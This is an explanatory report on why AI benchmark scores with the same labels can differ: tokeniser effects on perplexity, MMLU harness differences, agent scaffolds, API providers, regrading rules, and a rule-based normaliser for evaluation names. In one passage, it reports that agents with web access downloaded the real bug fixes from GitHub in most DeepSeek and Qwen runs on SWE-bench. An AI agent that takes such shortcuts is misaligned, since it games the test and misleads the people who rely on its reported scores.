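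When a model gets one attempt per question, all these metrics are the same. Meta's "em_maj1@1" looks like a majority vote over a single answer, which would make it ordinary exact match. The "(Pass@1)" that DeepSeek adds to GPQA Diamond is also just accuracy, though readers can tell from it that the model had no extra attempts.

### Perplexity per token and per word

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *L* is the total loss over the text and *N* is the number of units in it, perplexity is exp(*L* / *N*). A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely units.

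A metric label doesn't show its units. Batzner and colleagues compare results for two older Meta models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A script from research on model compression divides the loss by the number of tokens, while EleutherAI's harness divides it by the number of words. According to Batzner and colleagues, the total loss is the same in both cases.

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word | Implied tokens per word |
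|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.8605 | 12.2907 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.4687 | 8.7939 | 1.28 |

The last column follows from the other two. If the text has *T* tokens and *W* words, then ln(PPL_token) = *L* / *T* and ln(PPL_word) = *L* / *W*. The first equation gives *L* = *T* × ln(PPL_token), and putting that into the second gives:

ln(PPL_word) = ln(PPL_token) × *T* / *W*

*Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) uses the same conversion. For OPT-6.7B, the logarithms are 2.385 and 2.509, so *T* / *W* is about 1.05. For Llama-2-7B, they are 1.699 and 2.174, so *T* / *W* is about 1.28.

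OPT's perplexity is 2.0 times Llama-2's per token but only 1.4 times per word. Llama-2 is better on both measures, but much of its apparent lead per token came from dividing its loss by a larger number of tokens. A table that mixed the two measures could be even more misleading. If it listed OPT's perplexity per token and Llama-2's per word, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

The implied ratios deserve some caution because the two columns come from different programs, and the calculation assumes that their losses were identical. A model can read only a limited stretch of text at once, so the harness feeds it the articles in pieces, and tokens near the start of a piece have little context before them. In Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 Large scores 19.44 on WikiText-2 when the pieces don't overlap and 16.44 when each overlaps half of the one before. The logarithms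 of these scores differ by about 6%, slightly more than the 5% difference between those of OPT's two scores. If the programs split the text differently, 1.05 is not the true number of tokens per word. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) also found that perplexity is highly sensitive to the size of the pieces.

### Why tokenisers spoil the comparison

Tokens differ between models because each model family has its own tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. One tokeniser may keep a long word whole while another splits it into three. Suppose two models give a text the same total probability, but the second divides it into twice as many tokens. The second model's average loss per token is then half as large, so its perplexity is the square root of the first model's (3 instead of 9, for example), even though it predicted the text no better.

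A difference in tokenisers can reverse a perplexity ranking. In *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, Taylor and McCoy tested 19 models on WikiText-2, which came to 288,768 tokens with Llama 3's tokeniser and 328,704 with the one used by Mistral AI's Mixtral. Per token, Mixtral 8x7B scored 4.104 and Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 4.740, where lower is better. Taylor and McCoy then raised each model's perplexity to the power of its own token count divided by Llama 3's, which spreads the model's total loss over Llama 3's number of tokens. Mixtral's score became 4.989 and Gemma's 4.899, putting Gemma slightly ahead.

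Dividing by words or bytes has the same purpose, since those counts are properties of the text. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes word perplexity, byte perplexity and bits per byte as independent of the tokeniser. For a text of *B* bytes, bits per byte is *L* / (*B* × ln 2), which equals the base-2 logarithm of byte perplexity.

Schaeffer and Koyejo dispute that independence. They consider an untrained model that gives each of the *V* tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Its score in bits per byte is the number of tokens per byte multiplied by log₂ *V*. A larger vocabulary lowers the first factor and raises the second, but the two changes don't cancel out. On English web text, this score was lowest at about 24,000 tokens, so an untrained model with a vocabulary of that size would beat other untrained models. Two published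 tokenisers with vocabularies of the same size differed by 0.88 bits per byte in the same test.

Bits per byte is still useful despite this objection, because it measures how compactly a model and its tokeniser together can encode a text and avoids the error of dividing by different token counts. But it doesn't separate the model's contribution to a difference in scores from the tokeniser's.

### Which gaps can software fill?

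The table sorts the conversions by what software would need in order to make them.

| Needed | Conversions it allows |
|---|---|
| The label alone | "em_maj1@1" to exact match; byte perplexity to bits per byte; the direction of well-known metrics |
| One more recorded number | 0.41 to 41%, given the highest possible score; perplexity per token to perplexity per word, given the tokens per word |
| The original answers or option probabilities | "acc" to "acc_norm"; exact match to F1; strict to loose; prompt-level to instruction-level; pass@1 to pass@k or a majority vote |

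Some conversions in the last row don't need the full text of the answers. Pass@k needs only the number of attempts and successes on each problem, and changing the IFEval level needs only a pass or fail for each instruction. Converting a macro average to a micro average needs each subject's score and number of questions, so it falls between the last two rows.

Chain of thought isn't in the table because no one can tell from a model's immediate answers what it would have said after reasoning, so someone has to run the test again. Converting between scores based on option letters and scores based on the options' full text also requires a new run, because the prompts are different.

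Developers can make most of the other conversions possible by publishing more than the score. For example, Meta's *Llama 3.1 Evals*, a collection of datasets on Hugging Face, describes how the company derived the models' benchmark results, including the configurations it used.

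## How far can scores differ when the labels agree?

Two scores for the same model, benchmark and metric can still come from different evaluation settings. Changing the settings can shift a score by anywhere from no measurable amount to more than 20 points, depending on the type of benchmark and the model.

### Three ways to run MMLU

MMLU consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation code. Meta had adapted the original code by MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, while the leaderboard used EleutherAI's harness. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through Stanford's HELM.

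The prompts were nearly identical. Each contained five solved examples, then the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The original code and HELM began their prompts with a line naming the subject, which EleutherAI's harness left out. HELM and EleutherAI's harness put "Question:" before the question, and EleutherAI's also put "Choices:" before the options.

The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. The original code took the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D. HELM took the most probable token in the model's whole vocabulary, so if that token was "Zygote", the model got no point, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch".

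| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores from the original code and HELM never differ by more than 2.4 points. EleutherAI's harness scores LLaMA-65B about 15 points lower than either of them, but the three weakest models at least six points higher. When they have to pick a letter, those three models score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps they had not learned to connect letters with options but could still recognise some correct answers from the text. As with the IFEval variants, no fixed correction can convert one column into another.

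The choice of program also changes which model scores higher. The next table compares LLaMA-65B with Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. It shows LLaMA-65B's score minus Falcon-40B's for every pairing of programs.

| | Falcon-40B, original code | Falcon-40B, HELM | Falcon-40B, EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B, original code | +7.8 | +6.5 | +10.9 |
| LLaMA-65B, HELM | +7.9 | +6.6 | +11.0 |
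| LLaMA-65B, EleutherAI | −7.0 | −8.3 | −3.9 |

If both models are scored with the same program, LLaMA-65B leads by 6.6 points under HELM and trails by 3.9 under EleutherAI's harness. Mixing programs can put it anywhere from 8.3 points behind to 11.0 points ahead. All six scores are correctly labelled "MMLU", so a table built by name normalisation could show any of the nine possible gaps.

Recording the harness's name would have helped only until its code changed. While Hugging Face was writing its post, contributors to EleutherAI's harness rewrote the MMLU test to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning its whole leaderboard. Scores from before and after the change carry the same harness name, so a reader also needs the version.

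### Smaller gaps in 2024

A year later, the typical disagreement over MMLU was much smaller. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang tested 25 models and compared the results with the developers' own scores. The two scores differed by no more than two points for 18 models. The largest gap was for Anthropic's Claude 2.1, with a reported score of 78.5 and a HELM score of 73.5.

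All eight closed models in the comparison, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported. The developers may have picked prompts that suited their models, HELM's prompts may have been a poor fit, or both. Claude 3, for example, tended to reply in full sentences, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to answer with a single letter.

Even gaps of this size can reverse a close comparison. Mistral 7B scores higher than Microsoft's Phi-2 in the developers' figures (60.1 to 56.7) but lower in HELM (56.6 to 58.4).

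The prompting method could make a larger difference. Google announced that Gemini Ultra scored 90.04 on MMLU with a form of chain-of-thought prompting, and compared this with GPT-4's score from an ordinary prompt with five examples. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7, below the 86.4 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

### Prompts and temperature with reasoning models

The wording of the prompt seems to matter less for newer models that reason before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared how four public code libraries present GPQA Diamond and found that no two used the same combination of prompt and temperature. EleutherAI's harness defaults to a temperature of 0 for models accessed over the internet through an API, while the code for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models uses 1.0. Some libraries ask the model to think step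 by step, and others specify only the format of the answer.

Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss at high reasoning effort on GPQA Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much. Six points is about 12 of the benchmark's 198 questions. If the 198 are treated as a random sample of possible questions, a score of 77% has a standard error of about three points.

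Such a small test could easily miss an effect of two or three points, so this result doesn't prove that prompts have no effect. But a three-point gap between two GPQA Diamond scores is no good reason to blame the prompt or to conclude that one model is better. Epoch AI also found that developers' own scores on this benchmark match those from independent runs.

### The software around an agent

Agentic benchmarks give a model a task that takes many steps and requires tools such as a command line. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools, returns each tool's output and may shorten the conversation when it grows too long. Many papers and model cards also call this software a harness, as with Terminus-2 on Terminal-Bench.

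SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from 12 Python projects. For each one, the model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the same numbers as percentage points.

Some older models show similar or larger gaps. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) cite scores for OpenAI's GPT-4o of 23% with the SWE-agent scaffold and 33.2% with the Agentless scaffold. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% in Brand and Denain's own tests, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed to call the tools they were given, which made the whole attempt fail.

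Leading developers have begun to abandon SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro. Scaffolds can affect scores on SWE-bench Pro too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

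### Scaffold effects and ordinary reruns

These comparisons are hard to interpret without knowing how much a score varies between runs of the same setup. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two scaffolds. The same setup's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

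In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) point out that nearly all published scaffold comparisons rely on one run per combination of model and scaffold. They tested seven models in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, from pass to fail or the reverse. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

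Four of the models also attempted the other 447 tasks that worked in Liu and Han's setup. That gives 12 comparisons, each between two scaffolds running the same model, and in eight of them the 90% confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than five points. The average scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent over the four models were 0.2 points apart, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

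One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 attempts ended at that point. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, by contrast, scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks, although its scores in the two scaffolds were less than two points apart on the larger set.

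Liu and Han's results are compatible with the larger effects that Epoch AI found, because the two groups tested different models and scaffolds. Epoch AI notes that scaffolds influence weaker models most, and Liu and Han's models are newer. Poor connections between a scaffold and a benchmark may also have inflated some earlier gaps. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

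Internet access can matter more than the scaffold. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the project's real bug fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. Two model cards could both correctly label their scores "SWE-bench Verified, pass@1" even if only one score came from runs with web access.

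### Access to the model and the test machine

The same model can also score differently depending on which API testers use. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API instead of the older format that most providers support. MiniMax, another developer, reports a 23-point gap between its own API and that older format on τ-bench, where the model acts as a customer-service agent and uses tools to look up and change records. Epoch AI, which collected both figures, doesn't explain the second one.

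Testers can choose among many companies that run open-weight models for a fee. Epoch AI ran several models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaged four runs for each, and found that scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits. Others returned empty or unfinished answers, or had a lower output limit than they advertised. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some questions, and some providers don't allow that many. One provider never received the reasoning effort setting, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

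Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if it still produced an error after three retries. That is a fair way to compare providers, but it exaggerates the effect on published scores, because a careful tester would repeat the failed requests, as Epoch AI normally does before publishing a result. Errors were more common with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with the established Qwen3, so scores published soon after a model's release are most at risk.

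Scores on agentic benchmarks also depend on the machine that runs the task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and least computing resources. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which reduced timeouts and errors.

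In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and published the corrected set as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, so a table that mixes the two versions could be badly wrong, even though both versions rank the agents in nearly the same order (the rank correlation was 0.958).

By comparison, leaving out a few broken tasks changes scores little. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, and estimates that including the other 16 would change GPT-5 mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. In February 2026, it upgraded its scaffold, test environment and token limits, which raised scores so much that its main graph now leaves out the older results by default.

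### Grading the same outputs again

Some score differences arise after the model has finished running. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), which proposes a format for publishing complete records of agent runs, examined the code of 50 popular repositories for testing and training models and found that none showed the number of failed, errored or skipped runs next to the main score.

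Programs handle such runs differently. If a SWE-bench task times out in the middle of its tests, the official code counts it as a failure, while SWE-agent can leave it out of the total. FastChat, the code behind a chatbot test in which one language model grades another, removes an answer from the average if it cannot find a score in the grader's reply. If this happens often with a model's answers, its average could rise or fall without any sign of the cause in the result.

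Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two conventions can produce different values, 22 of them for task success and the rest for cost or time. The list shows that the problem is widespread, but not how often it affects published scores, because the team looked for disagreements. The two conventions are applied to exactly the same outputs in only five cases. At least one entry looks wrong. It gives a gap of 10.5 points for Falcon-40B on MMLU between the original code and EleutherAI's harness, whereas Hugging Face's figures, 55.8 and 52.7, are 3.1 apart.

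The regrading experiment by Masters and colleagues is stronger evidence. They took outputs that others had published and changed only the scoring rule.

| Benchmark | What the team changed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short coding problems) | Grading program or method of extracting the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA | Grading program or method of extracting the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether a missing solution counts as a failure | 2.3 |
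| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | Fixed rules or a language model as grader | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Check of the final database or of the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Definition of success | 20.9 |

The SWE-bench figure concerns the gap between two scaffolds, both using GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. If those tasks count as failures, Agentless leads by 15.6 points. Excluding them raises SWE-agent's score by 11% (a factor of 500/450) and Agentless's by less than 1%, which shrinks the lead to 13.3 points.

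The largest number in the table is the least surprising, because it comes from two metrics that measure different achievements. On MLE-Bench, 34.2% of the submissions did better than the median human competitor and 13.3% would have won a gold medal. These scores conflict only if a card labels both "pass rate".

On τ-bench, the choice of scoring rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This result is more troubling because both rules are reasonable ways to check whether an agent did its job. One compares the final database with the correct one, and the other checks which tools the agent used. An agent that reaches the right result with unexpected tools can pass the first check and fail the second.

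### Old HELM results, run again

Outputs can be regraded only if someone has kept them. Batzner and colleagues used stored outputs for a different purpose, to find out why repeating a published test gives different results. They reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared each score with HELM's official record for the same question. They matched the questions using a code computed from the text of the prompt and the reference answer.

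The questions matched for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The other three all involved Entity-Matching, in which the model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. The official records and the reruns each contained 1,000 questions, numbered in the same way, but had no questions in common. HELM draws its sample at random from a table, using a fixed starting value meant to make the selection repeatable. But a newer version of pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had put the rows in a different order, so the same draw picked different products. Matching the questions by number would have meant comparing answers to unrelated questions.

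The largest disagreement among the matched questions was for Pythia on a test of reasoning in plain English. In the official records, all its answers were empty and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and some were correct. The stored answers didn't show why, so Batzner and colleagues checked HELM's more detailed files and found that each official answer had begun with a line break. HELM treated a line break as the end of the answer and deleted everything after it. The official run used a commercial provider, Together.ai, while the new one ran the model locally.

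On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for all three models. HELM runs this test at temperature 1.0, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of getting a question right in any one run, the chance that two runs give it the same score is:

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.04 for every question, for example, two runs would agree on 92.3% of them. If the questions vary in difficulty, agreement is higher for the same average *p*. The formula assumes that both sides have the same number of answers per question, but the official files kept one and the reruns kept five. Chance is still a plausible explanation for most of the disagreement.

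Smaller differences remained, mainly for Pythia, where the model had given a different answer to the same prompt. Batzner and colleagues suspect the software that ran the model, but they can't use their records to separate the effects of numerical precision, the tokeniser, the copy of the model and the low-level code.

The percentages also measure agreement on individual questions, not the difference between overall scores. Two runs that disagree on 8% of questions can have almost the same average because many of the changes cancel out, as they did in Liu and Han's reruns.

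### Which settings matter for which benchmarks?

An agent's score generally depends more on its model than on its scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares eight models and four scaffolds on many benchmarks and finds that the differences between models span a range 5.2 times as wide as the differences between scaffolds. But the statistical analysis behind that figure assigns each scaffold a single effect for all models, so it would miss a case like OpenCode, which hurt one model's score and helped another's.

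Averages can also hide differences between benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well model rankings agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. The OnlineMind2Web estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, but that whole interval is below the one for CORE-Bench Hard, which starts at 0.631.

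High agreement overall doesn't protect every comparison. On CORE-Bench Hard, Batzner and colleagues list these scores for two Claude models:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2 | 77.8 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1 | 42.2 |

The newer model leads by 35.6 points in one scaffold and trails by 8.9 in the other. The scores are consistent with a test of 45 tasks. On a test that size, the 8.9-point gap would be four tasks and could be due to chance, but the 35.6-point gap would be 16 tasks, which is much harder to explain that way. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the scaffold can reverse the order of models on the same benchmark.

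The settings that deserve a reader's attention therefore depend on the kind of test:

| Type of benchmark | Can change a score by many points | Usually matters little |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, scored from probabilities | Scoring of letters or full answers; harness version | Small additions such as "Question:" |
| Questions answered after reasoning | Output limit; reasoning effort; provider errors | Prompt wording; temperature; method of extracting the answer |
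| Coding agents | Internet access; computing resources; scaffold, for some models | Scaffold, for most recent models; a few excluded tasks |
| Agents that use tools or websites | Grading rule; API format; scaffold | No setting has been shown to be safe to ignore |

GPQA Diamond scores from recent reasoning models can often be roughly compared if the names match, the runs finished without errors, and the reader ignores gaps of a few points. On τ-bench, the grading rule alone could make two scores with matching names differ by 17 points.

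## How does a rule-based normaliser work, step by step?

A rule-based normaliser cleans each label with fixed text operations, then looks up the result in a table of known names. The same label always gets the same answer until someone edits the rules or the table, and a person can trace any mistake to one or the other. Evaluation Cards, released in June 2026, uses this method. Reuel and colleagues publish its rules and show two records before and after processing.

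The project belongs to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who work on AI evaluation. It takes results from Every Eval Ever, the coalition's public repository, rather than running tests itself. Its benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, a collection that a language model writes from papers, dataset pages and software catalogues. The two sources have different maintainers and naming habits, so the normaliser has to make the names match.

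The paper counts 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the project's home page, EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, now gives 134,652, which is too many to match by hand. The software runs daily on a machine with four virtual processors and can rebuild the whole collection in under 20 minutes.

Some names have already changed before they reach the normaliser. Every Eval Ever has converters that turn the logs of common harnesses into its own format. According to Batzner and colleagues, the converter for Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute, can replace "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" with "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". A spelling rule could not work out the date from the original name, but the converter can add it because the log also records which model produced each answer.

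### Three passes over the records

In the first pass, the software flattens the records. Each record covers one model's run but can contain several benchmarks, several metrics for each, and an overall average. The software creates a separate row for every combination of model, benchmark and metric. A run with four benchmarks and two metrics for each would become eight rows, plus one for any average.

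Every row then needs its own identifier. In one published record, the result's identifier ends in "#gpqa_diamond#accuracy", which distinguishes it from any other result of the same run. EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, a 2026 collection of comments on the repository's format, mentions a bug in this step, since closed, that gave results for "arc_easy" and "arc_challenge" the same file name.

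In the second pass, the software looks for a canonical identifier for each model, benchmark and metric name and writes it next to the original string.

In the third pass, the software uses the canonical identifiers to attach descriptions to benchmarks. It then arranges the rows into pages for models, benchmarks and developers, and into a table of models against benchmarks. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description when Reuel and colleagues wrote their paper.

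The software leaves a cell empty if nobody has published a score for it. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, it will also keep first-party and third-party results in separate rows, even for the same model and benchmark.

### The cleaning rules

Reuel and colleagues describe four main operations for cleaning names. The Global MMLU Lite and pass@5 labels in the table are invented examples.

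| Rule | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | Changes capitals to lower case and replaces each run of spaces or punctuation with one separator | "MMLU-Pro" and "mmlu/pro" become "mmlu_pro" |
| Version | Moves a version at the end of a name into a separate field | "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" becomes "gpt-4o" and "2024-11-20" |
| Language | Finds a language or region from a fixed list and treats it as a split | "Global MMLU Lite French" becomes "Global MMLU Lite" and "French" |
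| Metric | Divides "metric on benchmark" into its two parts, and stores the *k* in pass@k as a number | "COT correct on MMLU-Pro" becomes "COT correct" and "MMLU-Pro"; "pass@5" becomes pass@k with *k* = 5 |

The surface rule is simple but handles many cases. For example, it converts both "OpenAI GPT-4" and "openai/gpt-4" to "openai_gpt_4", because it treats a space and a slash alike.

The version rule is harder to write because numbers at the end of a name have different meanings. The instructions for Every Eval Ever, also from Batzner and colleagues, list "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" and "claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219", which use two date formats, and "gemini-2.5-pro", which has no date. Reuel and colleagues also mention "gpt-4-0613", which has only a month and a day. But the number in MATH-500 is the number of problems, so moving it to a version field would make the subset look like the full dataset.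 A safe rule therefore has to look for specific patterns instead of removing every number at the end.

Even a correct division can lead to errors later. If the software stores Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1 as one benchmark with two versions, any table built from the rows has to use the version field, or it will mix scores that can differ by up to 12 points for the same agent.

The language rule deals with benchmarks such as Global MMLU Lite, which has a score for each language and an overall score. In the *Review summary*, one commenter complains that the repository's format offers no proper way to tell these apart. Searching for language names helps with the individual scores, but the software still has to assume that a score without a language is the overall one. Short language codes would be risky if the rule applied to every name. For example, "it" is the code for Italian, but "-it" at the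 end of a Google Gemma model's name means "instruction-tuned". Reuel and colleagues use the rule only to find splits in multilingual benchmarks.

The metric rule relies on the way HELM's records describe metrics, in phrases such as "Strict accuracy on IFEval", and works less well on looser descriptions. An example in the Every Eval Ever instructions has the description "pass@1 on code generation tasks". The rule would correctly find pass@1, but "code generation tasks" is not a benchmark. The result's own name, "code_generation", doesn't identify one either, and only the name of the source shows that the test was LiveCodeBench Pro. Adding "code generation" to the table of known names as an alias for LiveCodeBench Pro would fix this record, but it would also give the wrong benchmark to every other coding test with the same vague label.

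Storing *k* as a number lets the software use one entry for the whole pass@k family while still keeping pass@1 and pass@10 in different columns.

### Looking up a name

The table of known names, which Reuel and colleagues call an entity registry, maps each alias to its canonical identifier. It covers models, benchmarks, metrics, harnesses and organisations. The team started with a basic set of entries and added more from two public catalogues: hub-stats, which covers models on Hugging Face, and models.dev, which covers models that companies offer through an API.

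Both catalogues list models. In the team's own check, the matcher was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, probably in part because there is no similar source for benchmarks.

The software tries up to three ways of finding a match and stops at the first that works:

```
find(label, type):

    # 1. Exact alias
    if label is in the alias table for this type:
        return its canonical identifier

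    # 2. Normalised match
    key = label in lower case, without separators
    if key equals an alias treated in the same way:
        return that alias's canonical identifier

    # 3. Suffix stripping
    stem = key without any suffix on the short list
    if stem equals an alias treated in the same way:
        return that alias's canonical identifier

    # 4. No match
    put label on the list for human review
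    return "no match" and keep the original label
```

The methods are ordered from most to least reliable. An exact alias is the safest because the table contains the same string, including its punctuation.

The normalised match removes all separators, whereas the surface rule keeps one between words. The normalised match can therefore pair "OmniMath" with "Omni-MATH", which the surface rule alone would leave as "omnimath" and "omni_math". But it can also join numbers that should stay separate. "Qwen2.5-7B" becomes "qwen257b". If a source shortened Qwen2-57B-A14B, an older and much larger model, to "Qwen2-57B", that name would also become "qwen257b". As Reuel and colleagues describe the rule, the software would merge the two models unless the shortened name had its own entry in the alias table.

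Suffix stripping handles copies of a model that differ only in file format or in quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Reuel and colleagues keep the list of suffixes short because many endings identify a different model. Removing "mini" would merge GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o, and removing "Thinking" would merge Kimi-K2-Thinking with Kimi K2. A longer list would find more true matches, but each new ending could create false ones across thousands of models.

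If all three methods fail, the software keeps the row under its original name. Deleting the row would hide a published score, and choosing the nearest known name would sometimes put the score in the wrong column. A reviewer can add the missing alias later. Until then, the benchmark may appear twice in lists and counts, and readers looking at one entry will not see the scores in the other.

### Kimi-K2-Thinking on GPQA Diamond

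The simpler of the two published records comes from Writer, which tested Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking with its own harness. The record contains one model, one benchmark and one metric, so flattening it produces a single row. The table shows that row next to one from HELM's test of GPT-4o.

| | Writer's record | Row after processing | HELM's record | Row after processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking | moonshotai/kimi-k2-thinking | openai/gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | openai/gpt-4o |
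| Variant | not given | default | part of the model's name | 2024-11-20 |
| Benchmark | GPQA Diamond | gpqa_diamond | MMLU-Pro | mmlu_pro |
| Metric | accuracy | accuracy | COT correct on MMLU-Pro | cot_correct |
| Score | 0.8434343434343434 | unchanged | 0.713 | unchanged |

The normaliser changes little in the Kimi row beyond capitals and separators, because Writer filled in the fields carefully. The record has a separate field for the metric, so the software doesn't need to extract it from the description, "Accuracy on GPQA Diamond multiple-choice questions". Splitting that phrase at "on" would have produced a benchmark name that nobody uses.

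The result also depends on which field the software reads. Writer's record includes two other names for the model, "kimi-k2-thinking-sglang" and "sglang/moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking". SGLang is a program for running language models, not a file format or a type of compression. If either name had been the only one available, the lookup would probably have failed unless someone had already added it as an alias.

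The record's dataset field gives the split as "train". The only split in a Hugging Face dataset is often called that, so the label doesn't mean that Writer tested the model on training data. The software keeps the word with the source information and does not create a "train" split of GPQA Diamond.

The third pass gives this row the wrong description, that of the full GPQA set. The row probably inherited it from its parent, since EvalEval Coalition's *What Evaluation Cards is built on* explains that each benchmark family has one description, stored at the top of the family. But the processed row lists GPQA Diamond as a family of its own, so the software must have had some other link between the two, which the published rules don't include.

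The original model and benchmark names remain in the row, in the fields "raw_model_id" and "raw_evaluation_name". Anyone who doubts a match can check it without going back to the source.

### GPT-4o in HELM Capabilities

HELM's record for GPT-4o needs more processing. The software flattens its six results into six rows and marks the "Mean score" row as a summary.

Reuel and colleagues don't explain how the software recognises a summary. The record contains two clues, a metric description that mentions a mean of all columns and a dataset name, "helm_capabilities", that is also the suite's name. But the repository's format has no field that marks an average. In the *Review summary*, one commenter writes that their pipeline relies on guesswork, and gives "Mean win rate" in an older HELM suite as another example. A rule that matched only "Mean score" would miss that entry, while one that matched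 any name beginning with "Mean" would also exclude mean reciprocal rank, an ordinary metric for search results.

The MMLU-Pro row has a score of 0.713 and the metric description "COT correct on MMLU-Pro". The metric rule splits the description at "on", and the lookup then maps "COT correct" to its own canonical metric, "cot_correct".

The software kept it separate from plain accuracy, although both are shares of correct answers. Chain of thought appears only in the metric's name in HELM's record, so merging them would have removed that information from the row's main fields.

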